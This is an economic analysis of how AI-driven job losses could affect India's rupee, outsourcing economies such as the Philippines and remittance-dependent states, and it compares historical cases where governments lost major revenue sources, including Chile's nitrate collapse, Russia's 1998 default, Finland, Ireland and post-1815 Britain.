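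He is probably right that call centers are more exposed today. But engineering jobs will stay safer only if AI remains much worse at engineering than at handling claims, and programming is one of the skills AI has improved at fastest. A multinational that owns its Indian office can also cut staff there without breaking a contract with an outside supplier.

### Why did the rupee fall?

The rupee depreciated by 13.1% between March 31, 2025, and September 16, 2026, according to IANS's *Fair case for rupee to stabilise and appreciate from current levels* (2026). It fell to 96.9 to the dollar in May and has since recovered part of the loss, according to Business Today's *The rupee is back near 92 after hitting 96.9 in May* (2026).

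| Date | Rupees per dollar | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | About 85.5 | |
| May 2026 | 96.9 | High oil prices and foreign selling of Indian assets |
| August 5, 2026 | 95.15 | Oil back near $81 a barrel |
| October 7, 2026 | 96.78 | RBI raises its policy rate to 5.5% |
| November 25, 2026 | 92.0 | Foreign investors buy Indian shares |
| December 4, 2026 | 93.03 | RBI raises its policy rate to 6% |

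The December 4 close comes from the Gujarati-language news site Akila News (2026). At that rate, a dollar cost about 9% more than in March 2025, so the rupee had regained roughly a third of what it had lost between then and September.

India imports most of its oil, and the war with Iran made it much more expensive. In May 2026, the country's net oil bill was $14.3 billion, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier, according to *India's Merchandise Trade* (2026) by ICRA, an Indian credit-rating agency. That $5 billion increase made up most of the $5.7 billion rise in the monthly goods deficit. Software exports averaged about $18.5 billion a month in 2025-26, so the oil shock cost India as much foreign currency that month as losing 27% of its software exports would have.

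A loss of software exports would probably last longer than a rise in oil prices, because clients who have learned to manage without an outsourcing company have little reason to return. Oil prices can fall again when a war ends, and Brent crude dropped from above $100 a barrel in July to about $81 in early August, according to The Pioneer's *Rupee gains 13 paise against US dollar* (2026).

Foreign investors withdrew a net $9.3 billion from Indian shares and bonds in the six months to September 2026. July to September brought a small net inflow, so the net outflow from April to June must have been about $9.6 billion. The rupee reached its low in that earlier quarter, when India's current account deficit was about $6.2 billion. Investors' withdrawals therefore drained more dollars from India that quarter than the current account deficit did.

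AI is one reason investors might prefer other markets to India's. IntelliNews, in *India's depreciating currency a symptom of structural problems for New Delhi*, points out that India has few listed companies in chips or AI infrastructure. It also blames high taxes on trading and capital gains, and treats investment outflows as a minor but significant cause of the rupee's fall.

In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, using emergency powers that the Supreme Court later ruled could not be used for tariffs. The tariff didn't apply to software. It may have hurt the rupee in 2025 by lowering expected exports and frightening investors, but India's goods exports were at a record in May 2026, according to ICRA, so tariffs can't explain much of the rupee's weakness that month.

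### The chief economic adviser's explanation

Nageswaran gives AI a much larger role than IntelliNews does. In May 2026 he argued that the rupee was weaker than India's economy justified, given fast growth, moderate inflation, a small current account deficit and low foreign debt. He blames the AI boom for drawing money into dollar assets and away from countries outside the race to build data centers. India is concentrating on using AI instead of building AI infrastructure, so investors don't count it among the winners. He expects the rupee to recover when the AI cycle turns.

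This affects the budget differently from a loss of software contracts. If investors sell Indian shares to buy American ones, the rupee falls, but Indian programmers keep their jobs and continue to pay tax, and their employers earn more rupees for every dollar of sales. If AI replaces the programmers, the rupee falls and the tax base shrinks too.

Nageswaran compares India with South Korea, whose currency fell by more than 17% over the two years in which the rupee fell by over 13%. The comparison only partly supports him. The Korean won could have fallen because Korean savers and companies were investing in the United States, which fits the idea that AI attracts money to dollar assets. But Korea is one of the main suppliers of memory chips for AI data centers, so the won's fall doesn't fit the idea that investors punish countries for lacking an AI industry.

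The rupee's recovery also doesn't fit his explanation well. The rupee strengthened from 96.78 per dollar on October 7 to 92 on November 25, although AI companies hadn't stopped investing. Rao (2026), in *Rupee today, November 22*, attributes the earlier part of the November rally to foreign purchases of Indian securities, a weaker dollar and cheaper oil. A few days later, analysts cited in The New Indian Express' *Rupee jumps 69 paise to hit 92/USD* (2026) said foreigners were choosing Indian shares even as the dollar strengthened. Portfolio flows clearly matter, as Nageswaran says, but they can reverse while the AI boom continues.

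### The central bank's case for recovery

Poonam Gupta, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, argued in September that the rupee should stabilize and perhaps appreciate. She thinks services exports and remittances are large and resilient enough to keep India's current account deficit below 1% of GDP in ordinary times. High oil and gold prices had temporarily pushed the deficit up. She also expects new trade agreements to help exporters and new energy sources to reduce India's need for imported oil.

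Gupta also argued that the RBI could cover decades of deficits. In the previous two fiscal years, money flowing into India from investors and lenders had fallen short of the current account deficit by about $5 billion and $23.6 billion. From July to September 2026, India's foreign exchange reserves rose by $74.9 billion, more than three times the larger shortfall.

Much of that increase is borrowed. Indians living abroad put a net $122.8 billion into Indian bank accounts during the quarter, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. The RBI had encouraged these deposits by offering banks swaps, as Bandyopadhyay (2026) describes in *Why Is Rupee Falling Despite RBI's Big Moves?*. In such a swap, a bank gives the RBI the dollars it has collected from depositors and gets rupees to lend at home. The RBI also promises to sell the dollars back later on agreed terms, which protects the bank if the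 rupee falls.

The dollars go into the central bank's reserves instead of onto the currency market, which may be why they did little for the exchange rate at first. RBI governor Sanjay Malhotra acknowledged in August that the rupee had not risen as intended despite large inflows. Deposits, foreign loans and investment brought in about $117 billion more than the current account deficit, but reserves rose by only $75 billion, so about $43 billion must have left by other routes. Bandyopadhyay mentions that when people expect the rupee to fall, exporters delay selling their dollars and importers buy more protection against a fall than they need, both of which weaken the currency.

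The RBI tightened its limits on currency derivatives to discourage this, which did some harm to companies that use them for ordinary business. It also raised its policy rate from 5.25% to 5.5% in October, but the rupee closed that day at 96.78, its second-weakest level ever, according to The Pioneer's *Rupee slumps 43 paise to close at 96.78 against US dollar* (2026). It raised the rate again in December, to 6%. India's public debt is about 83% of GDP, so if the full 0.75-point increase passed through to the government's bonds, the government would eventually pay another 0.6% of GDP a year in interest.

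Gupta's case is reasonable for an oil shock, which reserves can help a country wait out. It is weaker for an AI shock, because it relies on services exports and remittances, which AI might reduce. Banks will also need dollars to repay the deposits when they mature. If software exports were falling by then, the RBI would have to supply those dollars while India was earning fewer.

For now, investors appear more confident in the rupee than they were in October. India's goods deficit widened to $40 billion that month, but the rupee gained strongly in November. Business Today's *India's $40 billion trade deficit raises concerns* (2026) reports that Axis Bank's researchers expect services earnings, returning foreign investment and cheaper oil to limit the pressure on the currency.

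### Citrini's scenario for 2028

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis," an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. It describes a scenario in which AI has caused mass layoffs and the American stock market has fallen by 38%. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued in a rebuttal that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

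The essay briefly describes a scenario for India's outsourcing industry in which AI coding agents cost little more than the electricity they use. Foreign clients therefore cancel contracts with Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro at a growing pace through 2027. India's services surplus disappears, and the rupee falls by 18% against the dollar in four months. By the first quarter of 2028, the government is in preliminary talks with the IMF, according to the passage that NDTV quotes in *Indian IT Sector At Risk?* Padmanabhan (2026), in *TCS, Infosys, Wipro at risk as AI threatens India's IT export engine*, stresses that these numbers are not forecasts.

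If the fall began at the December 2026 exchange rate, a dollar would eventually cost between 110 and 113 rupees, depending on how one measures the 18%. The rupee loses 4.5 percentage points a month in the scenario, six times the rate of its recent fall, when it lost about 0.75 points a month over 17 months.

The rupee has fallen about that fast before. In 2013, when investors expected the US Federal Reserve to scale back its bond purchases, the rupee lost about a fifth of its value between May and late August. India's current account deficit had been 4.8% of GDP in the preceding fiscal year. The wide deficit and a sudden loss of foreign money were enough to cause the fall, even though India's software industry was healthy.

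Citrini's assumption about exports is harder to defend than the fall in the currency. From July to September 2026, India's services surplus was about 5.6% of GDP. If all of it disappeared and nothing else changed, the current account deficit would rise from 2% to 7.6% of GDP, and an 18% depreciation would look mild. But the surplus also includes business services, transportation and other work that AI coding agents don't do, so it probably wouldn't disappear even if Indian companies lost most of their programming contracts.

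A price cut is a more plausible way for India to lose income quickly. In the essay, a procurement manager tells a software supplier that the manager's company might build the product itself with AI, and gets a 30% discount. If every foreign client got the same discount from its Indian suppliers, India would lose about $66 billion a year, or 1.8% of GDP, even if no contracts were canceled. The suppliers could protect their profits by using AI to lower their costs, but part of the savings would come from employing fewer people.

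The rupee fell in 2026 while services income rose, which so far contradicts the mechanism in Citrini's scenario. The 2026 data can't rule the scenario out, because most of the cancellations it imagines happen in 2027. It would look more credible if net services receipts started to fall in dollars while oil was cheap and foreigners were still buying Indian shares. Expensive oil and foreign share sales, the two main explanations for the recent depreciation, would not apply then.

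### The Philippines

The Philippines depends more on this kind of work than India does. Its outsourcing industry, which includes many call centers, earns about 8% of GDP, and its current account deficit was already 3.3% of GDP in 2025. The table shows the effect on each country of a hypothetical 30% fall in foreign receipts from these services, assuming nothing else adjusts.

| | India (software) | Philippines (outsourcing) |
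|---|---|---|
| Foreign receipts | About 6% of GDP | About 8% of GDP |
| Latest current account deficit | 1.4% (April–September 2026) | 3.3% (2025) |
| Loss of 30% of receipts | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Deficit after the loss | 3.2% | 5.7% |

The Philippine central bank held about $110 billion in reserves at the end of 2025, a little over a fifth of GDP. If foreign investors kept covering the original deficit, reserves could pay for the extra 2.4% of GDP each year for about nine years. But the central bank would stop much earlier, because a country needs reserves for emergencies. If it kept enough to pay for three months of imports, a common minimum, it could fill the gap for five to six years.

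That is long enough for the central bank to let the peso fall slowly while other exporters expand. But if foreign investors stopped financing the deficit entirely, reserves would have to cover 5.7% of GDP a year. The bank could sustain that for less than four years, or for just over two if it kept enough to pay for three months of imports. Reserves could run out even sooner if Filipinos moved their savings abroad. They are therefore most useful when exports fall without frightening investors.

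The table also overstates the initial damage. Outsourcing companies import computers and software, and foreign owners take some of the profits out of the country, so the Philippines doesn't keep all of the 8%. Laid-off workers would buy fewer imported goods. If these effects offset a quarter of the lost receipts, the deficit would rise by 1.8% of GDP instead of 2.4%.

The government would probably lose less in taxes than the country lost in foreign income. If half of the lost receipts had gone to wages and the state had collected 20% of those wages through taxes on income and spending, it would lose about 0.24% of GDP. The Philippines gives tax breaks to many exporters, so it has less tax on their profits to lose. A weaker peso could cost the government more than the lost taxes, partly because roughly a third of its debt is in foreign currencies.

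Rating agencies lowered the outlook for the Philippines' debt in 2026, but they cited energy and growth. Like India, the country imports most of its oil, so it would have faced much of this pressure even without AI. These changes are therefore only weak evidence that lenders already expect outsourcing income to fall.

### Can AI reduce remittances?

AI would reduce remittances directly by taking over migrants' jobs, so a country's exposure depends more on the kind of work its migrants do than on how much money they send. Software can already do part of an Indian programmer's job in California. Cleaning houses in Dubai, caring for patients in London or pouring concrete in Moscow would require capable and affordable robots, which will probably take longer to spread than software.

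India is unusual among the large recipients of remittances because many of its migrants are professionals. In an RBI survey for 2023-24, about 28% of remittances came from the United States, where many Indians work in technology, and about 19% from the United Arab Emirates, where many work in construction and services. At the latest quarterly rate, India receives about $157 billion a year in remittances. If AI reduced remittances from the United States by a fifth, India would lose almost $9 billion a year, or a little over 0.2% of GDP. A 30% fall in software exports would cost about eight times as much.

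Remittances may rise at first when migrants lose their jobs. An engineer whose visa depends on an employer may have to go home, taking years of savings along. A weak home currency also encourages migrants to send money, since each dollar covers more of their family's expenses. According to ICRA, a surge in remittances gave India a current account surplus in the first three months of 2026, but a surge like this isn't proof that migrants' jobs are secure.

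AI could also affect migrants through their employers' incomes. A family in which both parents lose office jobs may dismiss its nanny, and a city with falling salaries needs fewer new apartments. Some of the displaced office workers may look for manual jobs themselves, as they do in Anthropic's model, and voters may demand fewer work visas. But companies need many builders and electricians for data centers, and a country that grows richer from AI may hire more people to care for its elderly.

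Tajikistan shows that a country can depend heavily on migrants without being especially exposed to AI. The World Bank estimated that remittances were worth about 45% of its GDP in 2024, the highest share in the world. Most of the money comes from Russia, where many Tajiks work in construction and other manual jobs. AI is unlikely to replace many of them soon, but the country has almost no protection if they lose their jobs for another reason. A 10% fall in remittances would cost it about 4.5% of GDP, nearly twice the loss in the Philippine illustration.

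Such a loss would reduce the Tajik government's revenue mainly through taxes on spending, because migrants pay income tax where they work. If families spend 80% of what they receive and the government collects 10% of that spending, a 10% fall in remittances lowers its revenue by about 0.36% of GDP. A recession in Russia or stricter rules for migrants could cause a fall of that size within a year, long before robots can replace Tajik bricklayers.

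## What happened when earlier shocks destroyed a state's tax base?

Chile defaulted in 1931 and Russia in 1998, after each lost much of its revenue. Britain after 1815, Finland in the 1990s and Ireland after 2007 also lost important sources of revenue but kept paying their bondholders. Whether a government defaulted depended less on the size of its debt than on how soon the debt fell due and whether anyone would lend to it while it found new revenue. Russia defaulted owing only 57% of GDP, while Britain kept paying on a debt of about 200%.

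Chile is the only case in which a new technology directly removed the tax base, so it is the closest to what people fear from AI. However, the Great Depression struck before the government had finished adjusting.

### Chile: synthetic nitrogen and the default of 1931

Chile captured the nitrate deserts of Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883). Farmers used nitrate as fertilizer, and armies used it in explosives. In the 1890s, Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used worldwide, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The government charged a duty on every ton exported. Lüders and Wagner's *Export Tariff, Welfare and Public Finance* describes such a duty as a way for a state to claim the income from a scarce natural resource. The duty works well as long as buyers have no substitute for the resource.

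Nitrate revenue was so easy to collect that Chile cut other taxes. By the mid-1890s, the central government had abolished its direct taxes or handed them to local authorities. Taxes on the rest of the economy fell from about 7% of its output in the 1870s to an average of 4.5% between 1880 and 1919. *The War of the Pacific and Chilean public revenues* (Sabaté and Peres-Cajías, 2025) attributes this shift to deliberate policy choices. In 1917, export duties from the two nitrate provinces supplied just over half of national revenue, according to official figures in *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016).

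German chemists had meanwhile learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air and to turn it into nitric acid for explosives. When the First World War cut Germany off from Chile, the German chemical industry greatly expanded production. Bastias Saavedra concludes that synthetic nitrogen eventually displaced Chilean nitrate as the world's main source.

Alejandro Bertrand, who studied the world fertilizer market, warned Chileans in print in 1910, 1912 and 1915, but most people thought he was exaggerating. Wartime demand for explosives then raised exports to record levels between 1916 and 1918, which seemed to prove them right. An anonymous writer mocked Bertrand's "sinister" forecasts in a 1918 book.

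The collapse came a year later, in 1919, when Chile exported only a quarter as much nitrate as in 1918. The duty was a fixed sum per unit of weight, so revenue from it fell roughly in line with tonnage. For example, a government that gets half its revenue from such a duty would lose about 38% of its total revenue if exports fell by three-quarters. Production picked up in 1920 but slumped again in 1921 and 1922. By then, the value of Chile's nitrate output was 61% lower than in 1913, according to the series that González Miranda and colleagues use.

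The nitrate trade partly recovered later in the decade, and 1929 was a good year. But Chile was selling about as much as before, at lower prices, in a much larger market. The nitrate duty raised $30 million in the year before the government agreed to abolish it, according to Time's *Nitrate Trust*. Duties from the nitrate provinces had brought in about $39 million in 1917, when a dollar bought considerably more. Chile filled the gap with large foreign loans and new taxes, including an income tax.

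The government ended the duty because producers couldn't pay it and still cut their prices enough to compete with synthetic nitrogen. In exchange, the government took half the shares in a new national nitrate company and expected dividends to replace the lost revenue. This exposed the state to the risk that the company would make no profit. Profits were disappearing just as the plan began, and a later government dissolved the company in 1933.

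The Depression did far more damage in far less time. Chile's exports fell from $279 million in 1929 to $35 million in 1932, according to Wikiwand's *Great Depression in Chile*. Copper exports collapsed too, even though copper had no synthetic competitor. Foreign lending to Chile dropped by more than 90% over the same years, and the budget deficit reached 31% of government spending in 1931 and 37% in 1932. In mid-1931, Chile stopped paying its foreign debt.

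Bolivia and Peru, which no longer depended on nitrate, defaulted earlier the same year, so the Depression alone was probably enough to make Chile default too. But synthetic nitrogen had already turned a government with large, reliable tax revenue into one that needed foreign loans every year, a decade before the default. Sabaté and Peres-Cajías find that the newer taxes were too small to offset the state's dependence on natural resources in a crisis.

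González Miranda and colleagues go further, dating the structural crisis to 1919 and arguing that the industry had already lost its dominance by the 1920s. Their case is strong for the nitrate provinces, where mines closed and workers left in large numbers. It is weaker for the national budget, because the worldwide slump of 1920–21 also hurt nitrate sales, and Chile could still borrow abroad until 1930.

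After the default, the government restricted access to foreign currency and left the gold standard in 1932. The University of Chile paper *La Gran Depresion* describes how it also paid for its deficits by creating money, which contributed to rising inflation from 1932. Chile resumed partial payments in 1935 but did not reach a general settlement with its foreign bondholders until 1948. Nitrate never regained its importance, and copper gradually replaced it as the state's main source of mining revenue.

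A state that has relied on one easily collected tax can need decades to develop others. Before the War of the Pacific, Peru received up to about 80% of its revenue from natural resources. It lost most of that income when it lost territory in the war, and on the eve of the First World War its government was still collecting only a third as much per person as Chile's.

### Russia: the end of Soviet revenue and the default of 1998

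The Soviet government owned almost every business, so it barely needed a tax office. It took their profits directly, added a sales tax to the prices it set, and earned foreign currency from oil. Soviet budget revenue exceeded 40% of GDP.

Most of that system vanished after 1991. The new Russian government sold its companies and freed their prices, so it had to persuade private owners to declare profits and pay tax on them. Many paid late, in goods, or not at all. Output also fell by more than 40% between 1989 and 1996, according to a United Nations analysis republished by Third World Network. By 1997, the federal government collected only about 12% of GDP, although regional governments and social insurance funds together collected more than that.

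At first, the central bank covered the deficits by creating money, which caused very high inflation. From 1995, the government borrowed instead, as PONARS Eurasia's *Russia's Financial Meltdown* explains. Much of the new debt was in treasury bills called GKOs, which matured within a year.

For a while, this seemed to work. The average yield on government debt fell to 20% in September 1997, according to the Institute for the Economy in Transition, and President Boris Yeltsin declared that Russia would need no further IMF programs from 1999. Inflation dropped below 10% in February 1998 (Pinto and Ulatov, 2012, *Financial Globalization and the Russian Crisis of 1998*).

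The Asian financial crisis was making investors more cautious and lowering the price of oil. By early 1998, oil cost $10 a barrel, while Russia needed about $14 to balance its budget, according to The Moscow Times (2018). In the final days before Russia's default, yields on its treasury bills rose above 100%.

Even in mid-1998, Russia didn't look heavily indebted. Its debt was 57% of GDP and its deficit around 5%, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank. Short maturities and low revenue made that debt dangerous. Suppose a government owes treasury bills worth 10% of GDP and collects 12% of GDP in revenue. At a yield of 20%, the bills cost it 2% of GDP a year in interest, and at 100% they cost 10%. If nobody buys new bills, the government has to use five-sixths of its annual revenue to repay the old ones.

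On August 17, 1998, the Russian government stopped defending the ruble, defaulted on its domestic debt and suspended payments on commercial foreign debt for 90 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Russian Financial Crisis of 1998*. The ruble fell from about 6 to 21 per dollar, which made dollar debts three and a half times as large in rubles, and inflation rose above 80%.

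Economists still disagree about whether Russia had to default. PONARS Eurasia regards the borrowing policy as unsustainable in the long run, but attributes the timing and severity of the crisis to a change in market sentiment. *Russia's Financial Collapse* (1999) argues that the ruble was overvalued and had to fall, but that the default was "completely unnecessary." Kharas, Pinto and Ulatov (2001), in *An Analysis of Russia's 1998 Meltdown*, put more weight on weak public finances, which an overvalued currency had helped to hide.

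The treasury bills were in rubles, so the central bank could have created the money to repay them. That would have meant a weaker currency and more inflation, but Russia got both anyway. Defaulting was therefore partly a political choice. The government faced that choice because it spent more than it collected and had to raise new money from investors every few months.

Russia recovered much faster than Chile. The cheap ruble helped domestic producers compete with imports, and the oil price tripled within two years. In 2001 and 2002, the government introduced a flat income tax and a new tax on oil extraction, which gave it a tax base it could collect from. The Carnegie Endowment article, whose author was deputy governor of Russia's central bank in 1998, credits rising oil prices and says that Russia eventually repaid its debts. By then, some creditors had already taken large losses, including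 foreign banks, which wrote off more than a third of the Soviet-era debt they held.

### Finland: lost exports and failing banks, 1990 to 1995

Finland entered the 1990s with some of the healthiest public finances in Europe. Like other Nordic welfare states, it relied on taxes on wages and consumption. Public saving, which is revenue minus current spending, averaged 3.8% of GDP between 1985 and 1990. Public debt was only about 14% of GDP.

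Finland's trade with the collapsing Soviet Union suddenly fell by 70% in 1991. The Soviet Union had bought about 15% of Finland's exports, and exports made up 23% of GDP, so the direct loss was around 2.4% of GDP. Including the effect on other businesses, the lost trade accounted for roughly three percentage points of that year's nearly 7% fall in GDP.

Banks made the recession much worse. During the 1980s, Finland removed most of its controls on lending and foreign borrowing. Credit grew rapidly, and property and share prices doubled in real terms. Foreign-currency loans rose from around 14% of all lending to over 27%, and they often went to companies that earned only Finnish markkas. When the boom ended, asset prices halved. The central bank kept interest rates high to defend the markka, and many borrowers went bankrupt.

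Economists dispute how much of this was due to the lost Soviet trade. Some foreign economists consider it the main cause. Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen (2019), in *Can Large Trade Shocks Cause Crises?*, find that the direct effect was moderate and that weak finances amplified it, but that even the amplified effect explains only part of the depression. Honkapohja and Koskela (1999), in *The economic crisis of the 1990s in Finland*, call the episode "bad luck and bad policies." They think better policies would have left Finland with a recession instead of a depression.

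GDP fell by about 14% in total, and unemployment rose from 3% to almost 20%. By 1993, according to Gulan (2021), GDP was more than 17% below the level it would have reached with average growth since 1989. Tax revenue fell while spending on unemployment benefits rose sharply. Public saving went from a surplus of 3.8% of GDP to an average deficit of 5% in 1991–1993. The bank rescue cost another 7.5% of GDP. Public debt quadrupled in four years, to about 57% of GDP in 1994.

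Finland devalued the markka by about 12% in November 1991 and let it float in September 1992. The weaker currency at first hurt everyone who owed foreign currency, including the government, but floating let the central bank cut interest rates. The gap between Finnish and German short-term rates fell from seven percentage points in late 1992 to close to zero by the middle of 1993. Finnish goods became cheaper abroad, and exports grew by almost 10% a year between 1994 and 1997.

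Budget cuts and tax increases reassured lenders, but Jonung, Kiander and Vartia (2009) conclude in *The Great Financial Crisis in Finland and Sweden* that these measures also lowered private demand and deepened the crisis. Finland could postpone some of them because it had started with so little debt. The same borrowing would have taken a government that already owed 100% of GDP to over 140%.

The recovery resembles one of the outcomes that people fear from AI. Between 1994 and 1997, the economy grew by 4.8% a year but employment grew by only 1.2%. Capital's share of business income rose from 26.5% in the crisis years to 33.7%, so labor's share fell by about seven points. Some of that was the usual rebound in profits after a recession. Public saving still averaged -4.1% of GDP, barely better than in the depression. Bringing the debt ratio down took a deficit-cutting program from a new government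 in 1995 and several more years of growth.

Finland's experience shows that rapid growth doesn't quickly repair a budget when many people remain out of work, and that a government can survive several years of weak finances if investors expect it to fix them eventually.

### Ireland: taxes on a property boom, 2007 to 2010

Ireland had a broad tax base in 2000 but let it narrow. Tax revenue grew by 75% between 2000 and 2007, largely because of a housing boom. The government used the money to remove many workers from income tax, whose share of revenue fell from a third in 2000 to a quarter in 2006. The share from capital gains tax and stamp duty (a tax on property sales) doubled over the first half of the 2000s. These figures come from *The Financial Crisis in Ireland and Government Revenues* (Hickey and Smyth, 2015).

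When house prices fell, tax revenue dropped by a third in three years, to €32 billion in 2010. The next table shows how receipts from different taxes changed, using official figures from the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Collection by Sector*.

| Irish tax | 2007 (€ billion) | 2010 (€ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | 3.10 | 0.35 | −89% |
| Self-assessed income tax | 2.31 | 0.96 | −59% |
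| Corporate tax | 6.39 | 3.94 | −38% |
| Domestic value-added tax | 12.98 | 9.03 | −30% |
| Income tax withheld from pay | 10.16 | 7.78 | −23% |
| Social insurance contributions | 8.95 | 8.72 | −3% |

In the third quarter of 2010, average Irish house prices were 36% below their peak, according to Global Property Guide's *Ireland’s house prices plunge further as crisis deepens*. Capital gains tax revenue fell much more, because even a modest fall in prices can eliminate most of sellers' gains.

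The banks were also in crisis. The government guaranteed their debts in 2008 and later had to inject large amounts of capital. Bank support added 21.6% of GDP to the 2010 deficit alone. Public debt rose from 43% of GDP in 2008 to 123% in 2013.

Ordinary deficits added more to that debt than the banks did. The deficits came from lost tax revenue, higher unemployment and the spending commitments of the boom years. Hickey and Smyth attribute only about a fifth of the 2014 total to the banks, equal to around 22% of GDP or a third of the increase since 2008. The rescue cost more than this, because the government also spent savings from its pension reserve fund on it.

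Ireland uses the euro, so it could not devalue its currency or create money. By November 2010, investors were asking for yields it couldn't afford. It entered an €85 billion program with the European Union and the IMF, €17.5 billion of which came from Ireland's own reserves. The program meant the government didn't have to rely on the bond market for three years. From 2008 to 2014, it cut spending and raised taxes by a total of about €30 billion, roughly two-thirds of which was spending cuts. Ireland left the program at the end of 2013 without defaulting on its government bonds.

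Much of the recovery in revenue came from taxes on wages. In 2009 the government introduced a levy on income, which it later replaced with the Universal Social Charge. By 2014, income tax revenue was 26% higher than in 2007 and made up 41% of tax revenue, while taxes such as stamp duty and capital gains tax still raised less than half as much as before. Hickey and Smyth reasonably conclude that governments should rely on stable taxes such as income tax.

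That lesson is less comforting in an AI transition. Employment in Ireland fell by 15%, but most people kept their jobs at similar pay, so the government could ask them to pay more. If AI shrinks wages themselves, it will weaken the very tax that saved Ireland. (Ireland has since become dependent on another concentrated source of revenue, the corporate tax paid by a few multinationals.)

### Britain after 1815: high debt and displaced weavers

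Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars owing about 200% of GDP, according to Prospect's *UK public debt stands at almost 100 per cent of GDP*. By some estimates, the debt peaked at around 260% in 1819. Most government revenue came from customs and excise duties on goods such as beer, sugar, tea and tobacco. A wartime income tax supplied almost a fifth.

Parliament, not technology, removed Britain's income tax. The government had promised to end the tax with the war, but the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, saw no other way to pay for the transition to peace, according to Law & Liberty's *Reforming a Fiscal Revolution*. The House of Commons voted it down anyway in 1816, and Britain immediately lost about £15 million a year, just as soldiers were coming home to look for work.

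At the same time, machines were replacing hand workers. Britain had around 240,000 handloom weavers in about 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, and the pay of those who remained had collapsed. The economic historian Robert Allen describes the wider pattern in *Engels' Pause* (2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46% but real wages rose by only 12%, and profits took a growing share of national income. Wages began to catch up after 1840.

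Early industrial Britain is in one way the closest historical match to the pessimistic view of AI, because the economy grew while wages stagnated and the owners of machines received most of the gains. The government didn't tax those gains directly until 1842, when Robert Peel brought back the income tax. Yet Britain never defaulted, and by 1914 its debt was below 30% of GDP.

Taxes on consumption are part of the explanation. When a power loom replaced a weaver, the treasury lost only the duties on whatever he stopped buying, because he had earned too little to pay income tax. The population of Great Britain also roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851, so the number of people buying taxed goods kept rising. These taxes fell heavily on the poor, who spent most of what they earned.

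Growth also helped reduce Britain's debt ratio, but it was not enough on its own. During the 19th century, British government bonds generally yielded 3 to 4%, while the economy grew by about 2% a year in the first half of the century, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fiscal consolidation in earlier British history* (2013). Because interest rates exceeded growth, the debt ratio would have risen if the government had only balanced its budget before interest payments. The Economics Observatory likewise finds that budget surpluses did the most to reduce the ratio before the First World War, while the gap between interest and growth pushed it up.

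A simplified example shows how large the effort was. A government that owes 200% of GDP at 3.5% interest initially has to pay 7% of GDP a year in interest. If it covers all of this from taxes, it runs a primary surplus of 7% of GDP and its debt in pounds stays the same. If GDP grows by 2%, the debt ratio falls by about four points in the first year. The interest bill and the surplus needed to pay it also fall as shares of GDP.

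Britain did something similar for almost a century. Its debt fell by little more than a quarter, from about £900 million in 1816 to £651 million in 1914, while GDP in pounds grew about fivefold. *How Austerity Destroyed the British Empire* (Studebaker, 2015) quotes Thomas Piketty's estimate that primary surpluses averaged 2 to 3% of GDP over the century. They must have been well above that in the early decades, when interest made up close to half of public spending.

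Few democracies could keep this up. Only a small minority of men could vote before the 1832 reform, and in England and Wales fewer than one in five could vote after it. Prospect points out that the limited franchise gave creditors a strong voice in the House of Commons. Many of the people who received the interest could vote, but those who paid much of the tax on beer and sugar could not. According to Piketty, Britain spent more on interest than on education. Parliament also restricted poor relief in 1834, so displaced workers cost taxpayers relatively little.

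Creditors could see that the British government meant to pay. It returned to the gold standard in 1821 at the pound's prewar value, which increased the real burden of its debt but protected bondholders from inflation. *Fiscal financing regimes and nominal stability* (Bush, 2025) examines what British policymakers said about their plans. In the gold standard era, they used taxes and spending to stabilize the public finances, and the primary balance improved after periods of extra borrowing. They didn't use taxes and spending this way during the high inflation of the 1960s and 1970s, when nearly every adult could vote.

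### What separated default from recovery?

The table compares the five cases. GDP statistics for Chile in this period are too uncertain for a useful debt ratio.

| | Loss of revenue or output | Public debt (% of GDP) | Form of the debt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1919–1931 | Nitrate exports down 75% in 1919; all exports down 87% in 1929–1932 | – | Mostly foreign loans | Default |
| Russia, 1991–1998 | Output down over 40% in 1989–1996 | 57 in mid-1998 | Many short-term ruble bills, plus foreign debt | Default |
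| Finland, 1990–1995 | GDP down 14% | 14, rising to 57 | Bonds in markkas and foreign currencies | No default |
| Ireland, 2007–2013 | Tax revenue down a third in 2007–2010 | 43, rising to 123 | Euro bonds, then official loans | No default |
| Britain, 1815–1914 | Income tax, almost a fifth of revenue, abolished in 1816 | 200, falling to under 30 | Mostly pound bonds with no repayment date | No default |

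The clearest difference between Russia and Britain was the maturity of their debt. Russia had to replace a large part of its debt every few months. Most British debt consisted of bonds called consols, which had no fixed repayment date. If investors lost confidence, the price of consols fell but the treasury's interest bill stayed the same, so a run by lenders, which can turn a manageable debt into a default, was almost impossible in Britain.

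Borrowing in foreign currency made the crises in Chile and Russia worse, but it didn't decide the outcome alone. Finland's government also owed a lot in foreign currency, and the markka fell sharply, but investors kept lending, probably because the government had started with little debt, had a working tax office and was cutting its deficit. Ireland had lost investors' confidence by late 2010, but its European partners had strong reasons to lend, since an Irish default could have spread the crisis to their own banks. Chile had no such lender in 1931. Russia received help from the IMF in July 1998, but it wasn't enough to stop investors from leaving.

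All the governments that avoided default also had another tax to fall back on. Britain had duties on consumption, Ireland had income tax, and Finland had both. Of the two that defaulted, Chile had neglected its other taxes for forty years, and Russia could not yet collect its taxes reliably. This evidence is only suggestive. Five dramatic cases can't show how often a loss of revenue leads to default, and some of these advantages tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a country with a capable tax office also finds it easier to sell long-term bonds.

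These crises differ from an AI transition in an important respect, because output fell in Chile, Russia, Finland and Ireland (by 14% in Finland), and much of the lost income disappeared. AI should raise output. The wages that people lose would mostly turn into profits or lower prices, and a government could tax the profits or the extra spending.

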